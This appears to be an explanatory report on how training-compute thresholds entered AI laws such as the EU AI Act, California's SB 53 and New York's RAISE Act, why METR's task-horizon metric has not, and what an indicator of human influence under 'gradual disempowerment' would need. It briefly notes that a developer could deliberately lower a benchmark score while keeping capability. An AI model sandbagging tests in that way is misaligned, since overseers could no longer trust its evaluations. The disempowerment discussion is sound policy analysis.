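# What made AI metrics usable by lawmakers, and what an indicator of human influence would need

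## What a number does in a law, and what human influence means

An indicator is a number, produced by a stated method of measurement, that stands for something harder to observe. A school's average test score is an indicator of how well its pupils learn. The amount of computation a company uses to train an AI model has become an indicator of how dangerous the model might be, and it moved into law quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two examples. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, put reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets heavier duties for developers above 10²⁵, and those duties have applied since August 2025. Most figures about the condition of a society trigger no legal duties, even when governments and institutes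 publish them for decades. This difference matters to researchers who fear that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy and the state as AI takes over their work, and who want a way to measure that loss.

### Triggers, limits and reports

Governments use numbers to trigger duties, set limits and inform reports. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from record-keeping obligations that larger businesses have to meet. Another US law caps lead at 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a product for children of 12 and under. Reports can draw on surveys, such as one from 2023 in which 48% of 1,500 Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and 38% were optimistic or excited. All three examples come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*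 (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which a working group of academics produced at the request of the state's governor.

A trigger, usually called a threshold, is a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and imposes duties on whoever exceeds it. For example, a shop whose revenue reaches $600,000 has done nothing wrong but must do more paperwork. A limit makes it illegal to exceed the value, so a toy with 150 parts per million of lead cannot lawfully be sold. The AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ operations is a threshold. Anyone may train a model with more operations than that, but the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

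Revenue and lead content are binding indicators, because their values change what the law requires or allows somebody to do. The survey result is a published indicator. It appears in an official report, and legislators may well have it in mind when they draft a bill, but no company's obligations would have changed if the shares had been reversed. Some indicators fall between these two kinds. The AI Act also lists figures, such as a model's number of registered users, that the regulator may consider when it judges models by something other than compute. These figures have legal standing, but an official must make a judgement before they lead to any duty.

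### Three numbers about AI

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia A100, a chip that developers use to train models, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 of them about a year.

Training cost is the money a developer spends on that computation. Heim and Koessler estimate it at roughly $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, which covers renting chips for the final large run but not salaries or other computing.

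An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit evaluator METR cautions that the time horizon is not how long a system can work alone, and that an eight-hour horizon does not prove AI can automate every job.

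Compute and cost are input metrics, which describe what went into a system. Time horizon is a capability metric, which describes what the system can do in tests. Impact metrics, such as the number of users or the resulting harm, describe what happens once people use the system.

None of the three AI numbers measures danger itself. The lead content of a toy does, because lead is what poisons the child, so a legislature can base a flat prohibition on it. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute goes with lower loss (fewer prediction errors), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is loose, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They conclude that crude numbers should carry cheap, provisional duties, and that costly or final duties should wait for numbers that track risk more closely. Under this rule, compute serves as an initial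 filter that picks out models for closer examination. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends the same use in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, along with a mechanism for updating the threshold. The rule also holds outside AI, where a number too rough to be a good limit may still be adequate to trigger an inquiry.

### Human influence, and how people might lose it

Human influence is the degree to which an economy or government responds to what people want and decide. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this influence could decline, and later writers start from its account.

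Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer large institutions partly on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike, and partly without trying, because the institutions cannot run without them. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and it needs most people to obey the law voluntarily. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the researchers hold that this need pushed states towards mass schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictatorship needs human police, who can refuse an order. Countries that live on oil revenue suggest what happens when the need weakens. Their governments can do without citizens' taxes, citizens take less part in politics, and the rulers buy the loyalty of the few groups that matter to them.

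The economy depends on people in a similar way. Labour's share of US GDP has been around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Firms serve consumers because consumers have money, which they earn mainly by doing work that firms need.

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that human influence could shrink step by step as AI replaces human participation, with no sudden takeover. Suppose machines come to do most work better or more cheaply than people, including the work of officials, soldiers and judges. Money no longer flows mainly to workers, the state draws its revenue from AI profits, and a government that neglects its citizens loses little. People still vote and shop, but their votes have less influence and they have less to spend. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or malfunctioning, because firms and ministries follow their own incentives,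 and those that hold back from using AI lose ground to those that do not. Influence lost in one institution is also hard to restore through another. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people can live on it, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

The scenario is still a hypothesis. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it contains only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas societies reflect on what is happening to them, people organise and fight back, and many past trends have reversed. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the companies that profit from replacing people would also gain the means to shape policy and public opinion in favour of doing so. The disagreement comes down to whether resistance gathers while institutions still need the people who resist. Both sides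 argue from historical analogy, and nobody has a measurement that would settle it.

Kulveit and colleagues want measurement largely because the early stages could look like success. In what they call relative disempowerment, GDP grows, public services improve and crime falls, while people have a shrinking role in economic and political decisions. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, would be obvious, but by then they might be unable to respond. The usual statistics would look good during the period when a warning could still help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have ceded authority, and adds that the concept still needs a formal framework to define it.

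Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that for many of the systems in question "we lack external reference points", which is a serious obstacle to measuring human influence. A laboratory can check a lead test against a sample whose lead content it already knows, but nobody has a state or an economy of known responsiveness to use in the same way. Every society so far has also needed human labour, so nobody has observed how responsive a society is when it doesn't. This problem affects all the metrics they propose, from AI's share of GDP to the complexity of legislation. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open where the tipping points lie, so a legislature that wanted a threshold for human influence would not yet know what value to set.

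Whether an economy responds to what people want is also hard to judge, because culture shapes wants, as Kulveit and colleagues note. A culture full of persuasive AI might lead people to want whatever the economy happened to deliver, which would make the economy look perfectly responsive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that, because humanity has no central authority or stated objectives, its control is best understood as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. On that view, a useful indicator would have to measure whether people can still change their collective goals, not only whether they are satisfied.

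### Four features of a usable number

Legislators may have taken up the AI numbers because these numbers share, to different degrees, four features. Each number can be known before deployment, meaning before a company releases its model. It is a single figure, outsiders can check it, and it is hard to game, meaning hard to change without changing what it stands for. These features come from two works on how to design AI rules.

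In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues name three practical considerations for choosing a threshold. The first is determination time, the earliest point at which anyone can know a quantity. A developer estimates training compute before training starts, for its own budget, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on society appear only after release. Timing matters because a duty of care over training data is of little use if the developer learns after release that the duty applied. The second is measurability, which covers how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. The third is external verifiability, the ability of someone other than the regulated company to measure the quantity. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California built a law on the group's general approach, and that law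 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

The other is the earlier list by Heim and Koessler of the useful properties of training compute. It overlaps with the California criteria on timing, ease of measurement and outside checking, which cloud companies that rent out chips could help to provide. It adds that compute is "unidimensional", a single quantity, whereas the quality of a data set has many aspects. It also adds that compute resists evasion. A developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, but could deliberately lower a benchmark score and keep almost all of the capability. Better algorithms, which reach a given capability with less compute, cause a separate problem called drift, in which a number loses its connection to what it stands for although nobody is cheating.

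Of the four, reduction to one figure is the most open to dispute. When something has many aspects, a government can show several indicators together in a dashboard or combine them into a composite index with chosen weights. Bommasani and colleagues agree with other researchers that a single threshold metric is inadequate for governing AI, though a single figure may be the easiest thing to write into a statute.

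The four features leave out two properties that Heim and Koessler list. The first is risk-tracking, the correlation between compute and danger, which they consider the most important property and perhaps the most controversial. LawAI, in comments on a draft of the California report, also asked for a threshold that correlates with the risk or benefit at issue. The second is cost-tracking, which means that heavy compute costs a lot of money, so a threshold spares start-ups and universities. Either property, rather than the four features, could be the real reason for adoption. Legislators may have picked compute because they believed it was linked to danger, or because exempting small firms made a bill easier to pass.

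The four features are a hypothesis about adoption, because both works advise on what a good threshold needs and neither set out to explain why legislatures adopted some numbers and not others. Heim and Koessler also drew their list from compute, so the fact that compute scores well on it doesn't support the hypothesis. Numbers from outside AI are a fairer test. An indicator that binds a government even though officials learn its value late and can manipulate it would count against the hypothesis. So would an indicator that has all four features but that no legislature has ever used.

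## How training compute and training cost became legal thresholds

A developer calculates training compute by multiplying four numbers: the operations one chip performs per second, the length of the training run in seconds, the number of chips, and the utilisation, meaning the share of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Chips fall short of their rated speed in real training runs, and at 60% utilisation the same job takes about 88,000 chip-weeks.

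A legislature still has to decide which operations count, and LawAI notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large main run in which a model learns from general data. In the cases they knew of in 2024, later fine-tuning on narrower material usually added about 1% to the total, and at most 14%. The EU and the American states count both stages, and the EU also counts operations used to generate artificial training data. Chips run faster on numbers stored with fewer digits, but the American definitions count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

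Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) converts the two best-known thresholds into dollars. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that Nvidia's H100 chip performs 2,000 trillion operations per second, runs at 40% utilisation and rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, close to Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million. Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million for 10²⁶ and $10.4 million for 10²⁵. These are prices from March 2024, and a dollar buys more computation every year. Clark also priced 10²⁶ operations on the older A100 chip, at 60% utilisation and $0.80 an hour, and got $119 million before any allowance for failures, about 70% more than on the H100.

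### The American order and the European presumption

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, contained the first compute threshold in law. It applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Developers of these models had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

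*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a survey by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, reports that the order's drafters meant its figures to be temporary. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no compute threshold. Legislators added one during the negotiations. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can present evidence at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using other criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, and can amend the threshold as technology changes.

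The Commission explains the figure by saying that the capabilities of models above it "are not yet well enough understood". The 10²⁵ threshold therefore marks the limit of official knowledge more than a measured level of danger. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that neither the EU nor the US explained why their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The difference affects how many companies are covered. Clark believed in 2024 that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

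EU officials later used compute to decide when a model counts as "general-purpose", which the Act had left open. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* (2025) describes a consultation draft in which the Commission's AI Office proposed a threshold of 10²² operations for models that generate text or images. Models above the threshold would carry lighter duties, such as documenting their training and adopting a copyright policy. A company that modified another company's model would also take on duties if it used more than a third of that amount. The AI Office acknowledged in the draft that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and said it was looking for alternatives. In the final guidelines of July 2025, the Commission kept compute as the test and raised the threshold to 10²³.

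The US government kept using compute thresholds after Biden's order was revoked. A Treasury rule that took effect on 2 January 2025 bans certain American investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10²³ operations. The rule fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's advice that a crude number should trigger only light and provisional duties, because it bans investments above the higher thresholds. But the government was trying to restrict a rival's access to capital, so it had less reason to worry about catching harmless models.

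Other countries have adopted or considered training compute as a legal measure. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the government set by decree. In China, an early draft of an AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

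State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new covered model. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

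The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting to its threshold. He wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted, or more so, and that the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system and whether it made critical decisions.

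A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, whose threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in Biden's revoked order. Newsom's objection to compute therefore seems not to have been decisive, and the bills differed mostly in the duties they imposed. Under SB 53, developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish, and follow, a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law contains no shutdown requirement. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

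Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called its 10²⁶ threshold "an acceptable starting point", while acknowledging that it might not cover some powerful models. The industry group Chamber of Progress called the number arbitrary. The legislature recognised the doubt in the statute by ordering the state's Department of Technology to review, by 1 January 2027, the definition that uses the threshold.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

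New York's RAISE Act changed similarly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators passed a bill in June 2025 with a double test of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. The bill also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the text with California's or veto it. The negotiated version kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the cost test, the distillation clause and the prohibition, and it cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

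The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also differs from California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Accredited universities are exempt when they do academic research.

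Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act has the same two thresholds, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies one large addition, a requirement that developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect in January 2027, though many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

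A pending federal bill would replace all three state regimes. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, and it went to two committees. Every developer above 10²⁶ training operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

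The bill would use compute to decide who has to report, but its harshest power, suspending a model, would also require evidence about that model. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar division. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order could last up to 90 days and would require a written finding, with a new finding for each renewal.

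| Text | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 | Main consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for mainly biological data | Revoked January 2025 | Notify the government, share test results |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force; duties since August 2025 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents |
| US Treasury investment rule | 10²⁵; 10²⁴ for mainly biological data; 10²³ for notification | In force since January 2025 | Investors may not make certain deals, or must report them |
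| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million in cost | Vetoed September 2024 | Reasonable care, ability to shut down |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Transparency report; safety framework above $500 million in revenue |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Safety duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Starts January 2027 | As in California, with faster incident reports |
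| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ | Starts January 2027, many duties in 2028 | As in California, with annual audits |
| US FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Pending in the House | Reports; heavier duties by revenue and spending |

Legislators have chosen compute independently less often than this list suggests. California, New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all use the phrase about integer or floating-point operations that first appeared in Biden's order, and New York's governor insisted on California's text. Copying another state's threshold spares companies a second compliance system, whether or not the number is a good one. As evidence of why lawmakers adopted compute, the American texts are therefore closer to one decision than to five. Colorado's 2024 statute had no compute threshold and instead covered AI systems that help make consequential decisions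 about people, in areas such as employment, lending or housing.

The changes in California and New York suggest that a crude number is easier to enact when the duties attached to it are light. In both states the governor resisted a bill with demanding obligations but signed a milder one with the same figure. Both governors also faced pressure from an industry that wanted milder laws regardless of the metric, so these cases can't show how much the crudeness of the number mattered.

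### Why money moved from the model to the company

Training cost has been less successful than compute as a legal threshold. Of the texts in the table, only SB 1047 set a dollar threshold for training an individual model. The first version of the RAISE Act had one too, but negotiators removed it. One difficulty, which Clark's figures show, is that the same amount of compute can cost different amounts. Two developers could perform exactly 10²⁶ operations, one on H100s for $69 million and the other on A100s for $119 million, and a $100 million threshold would cover only the second. Clark's H100 figure assumes a bulk-discounted price of $2 an hour, and a developer paying more than $2.88 would pass $100 million. Whether failed runs count also matters, since Clark's allowance for them raises the $69 million to $104 million.

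The cost of a training run also depends on accounting choices. A company that buys its chips can spread their price over several years and several models, so its books may not contain a single figure for one run. SB 1047 avoided this problem by valuing the computation at average market prices for cloud computing when training began. A developer's discounts and bookkeeping therefore didn't affect the result, but the developer had to estimate the average price.

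The double test in SB 1047 would also have become looser as chips got cheaper. At a chip rent of $2 an hour and with no failed runs, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ would not have been covered. If the rent fell to $1, the effective threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10²⁶. The double test spares small developers, but it also exempts increasingly powerful models without anyone deciding that they are safe.

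A compute threshold alone has the opposite problem, because as prices fall, organisations with less money cross it and find the duties harder to bear. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in 2026, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. To address this, California, New York and Illinois use compute to identify the model and revenue to identify the companies that can afford the heavier duties. Companies also already calculate their revenue every year for other purposes, whereas only the developer has a reason to calculate the cost of one training run.

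A revenue threshold can miss an AI laboratory that raises billions from investors before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft that defined large developers by revenue alone. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Canary Institute objected that a rich laboratory without revenue could train frontier models and have no obligations, citing the start-up Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion. The later bill adds a test of spending on AI development, and counts the money whether the company has "expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized" it. This removes the accounting choices that complicate cost thresholds, although the test covers spending on all of a company's AI work over three years, not the cost of one model. But a company must meet both the revenue and the spending tests to reach the heavier tiers, so a laboratory that spends $10 billion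 and earns nothing would still only have to file the basic reports.

### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Scientists disagree about whether compute was the right choice. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds that some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds, some oppose them, and some accept them only alongside measures closer to risk.

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that a fixed compute threshold is a poor proxy for danger and may soon be obsolete, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Later developments support parts of her argument. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to distillation, which can transfer powerful capabilities with a fraction of the operations, and to designs that activate only part of a model at a time, whose developers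 claim large savings. Developers have since trained some frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Some of the best evidence for Hooker's argument comes from Heim and Koessler's own paper. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute count. A developer could therefore make a model far more capable with little change in the compute counted under the law.

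Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker misjudged what the thresholds are for and how existing regulations use them. They want to use compute only as a first filter. Direct risk estimates and capability tests track danger better but are much harder to produce, so they come afterwards and help decide what a developer must do. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation.

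The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of compute thresholds. Hooker's objection is strongest where compute settles the outcome, as in the Treasury's investment ban, and weaker where it only starts an inquiry. Light duties reduce the harm of catching a safe model, but they do nothing about a dangerous model below the threshold, which the filter never selects for testing. Newsom made the same complaint in his veto message. Heim and Koessler reply that other rules, which don't depend on compute, cover part of this risk, but the rest remains uncovered.

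Laws differ in how they handle models that a threshold misses. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a default that officials can override in either direction, so the Commission can designate a model below it. California's SB 53 gives officials no such power, so the legislature would have to change the definition to cover such a model. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of each operation, and reasons to raise it if models near the line turn out to be harmless or too many small developers cross it.

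The FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it. The official would have to review the figure at least every two years and consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". The Canary Institute wants the bill to let officials lower the threshold instead. Under the current draft, if developers learned to build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass a new act to bring it under the law.

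## How task horizons reached policy documents without becoming a legal threshold

A legislature that distrusts compute as a guide to danger could instead use a model's test results. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). It soon became common in public debate about AI, but legislators have kept measuring compute, counted in operations.

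### From timed tasks to one number

METR begins with a set of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

METR then finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to make timed attempts at the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. A typical task gets about four human attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For the 29% of tasks with no usable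 human times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

Next, the AI attempts every task six to eight times, with the same instructions and no help. METR fits a curve to the results. Alexander Barry set out the formula in a note for METR (2026), and it can be rewritten as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The formula also means that the odds of success are (h/t)^β.

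If a hypothetical AI passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The only curve through both points has β = 1 and h = 4, so the time horizon is four hours, although no task in the set takes four hours. If the AI instead passed 40% of its attempts at the 16-hour tasks, the curve would be flatter, with β at about 0.65, and the horizon would more than double to about 8.5 hours.

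No curve fits all 228 tasks exactly, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To see how much the result depends on the particular tasks, METR redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time. It reports the middle 95% of those results as the interval beside its estimate.

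A 50% horizon also hides how much a model's success rate varies between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The figures so far

The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in a revision called Time Horizon 1.1 and got the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. Recent growth was faster. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper was published, which is one doubling every three and a half months.

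The pace surprised people at METR too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled forecasting on 14 January that the best model would reach a task horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours.

| Model | Estimate added | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
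| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

When METR added Mythos Preview, the last model on the original chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

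### Hours of work on a single line

Most measures of AI capability use units that mean nothing to outsiders. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 50 benchmarks into one score, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when the index's makers changed the scale. Task horizons are measured in hours of skilled work, which need no explanation. Nguyen and Fithian consider this link to an outside scale the central idea of the method, and they compare it to the older Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading ability.

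The chart is also easy to grasp, with release dates along the bottom, hours up the side and a rising line. The *New York Times* has compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that shaped climate policy. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026), published on the general news page of the radio station Coast FM, described the whole tech world as hanging on each update.

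*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research that governments commissioned. Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, whose advocates they say include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, also uses the chart in a model of when AI could take over the work of programmers. The model's forecast depends heavily on how the chart's trend continues, and Kwa notes that changing one assumption about the trend's curvature can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

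All of these uses treat the time horizon as a published indicator, and none of the nine laws and bills compared earlier sets a threshold in hours of human work. A horizon could still acquire legal weight in two indirect ways. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists tests of a model's capabilities and level of autonomy among the criteria for designating a model, so the Commission could cite a time horizon as evidence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that included a time horizon in its framework would be legally bound by it.

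### What the vertical axis measures

The chart persuades people because its line climbs steeply, and critics have asked whether the steepness reflects AI progress or the choice of unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. A good axis would be an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts of the thing measured, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A maths test lacks this property, because someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but not 50% better.

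Lewis shows that the time horizon is close to a simple transformation of the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each additional six percentage points or so doubles the horizon. A chart of the share itself would rise in roughly straight lines, with a bend upwards around 2024. Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because people need disproportionately more time as tasks get harder for them. A child may take minutes over a multiplication that an adult does from memory, but few would conclude that the adult is hundreds of times better at maths.

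Treating hours as amounts of capability also has odd consequences. METR's figures give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. That 426-minute increase would make this one upgrade a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds similar faults in other measures, including pretraining loss, which is precise but not known to be proportional to ability.

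Nguyen and Fithian tested how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI systems, which they estimated with a statistical model. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling of human time adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty, which fits Lewis's suspicion that steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth in hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the hours have grown exponentially.

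The disagreement is therefore about which quantity matters. Employers buy labour by the hour, so there is a reason to count hours when estimating how much work AI could replace, but not when judging how intelligent it has become. Kwa claims only that METR's method turns test results and human timings into an intuitive comparison with people. Lewis concludes that economic figures are the least bad summary, because it is obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter.

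This criticism weakens forecasts and talk of acceleration, but it does little to explain why the task horizon has no legal force. A threshold only requires ranking models correctly and drawing a line between them, and Lewis accepts that existing measures can usually rank models. A legislature that wanted a threshold in hours would have a more practical problem: determining which side of the line a particular model falls on.

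### Why no law has a threshold in hours

Task horizons are absent from legal thresholds partly because the method is new. METR published it in March 2025, after Biden's order and the EU's AI Act. But the California, New York and Illinois laws came later, as did the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill, and all four use the older measure.

If one of these laws had set its threshold at eight hours, a working day, the developer of Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a respectable argument that the model was exempt. Barry's analysis for METR puts its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 tasks whose contents are public. Opus 4.6 had done especially well on a few of the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the scores reflect real skill, but he also considers it reasonable to use only the private tasks. In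 the same month, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which could also have moved a model across the threshold.

The human timings add more uncertainty. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

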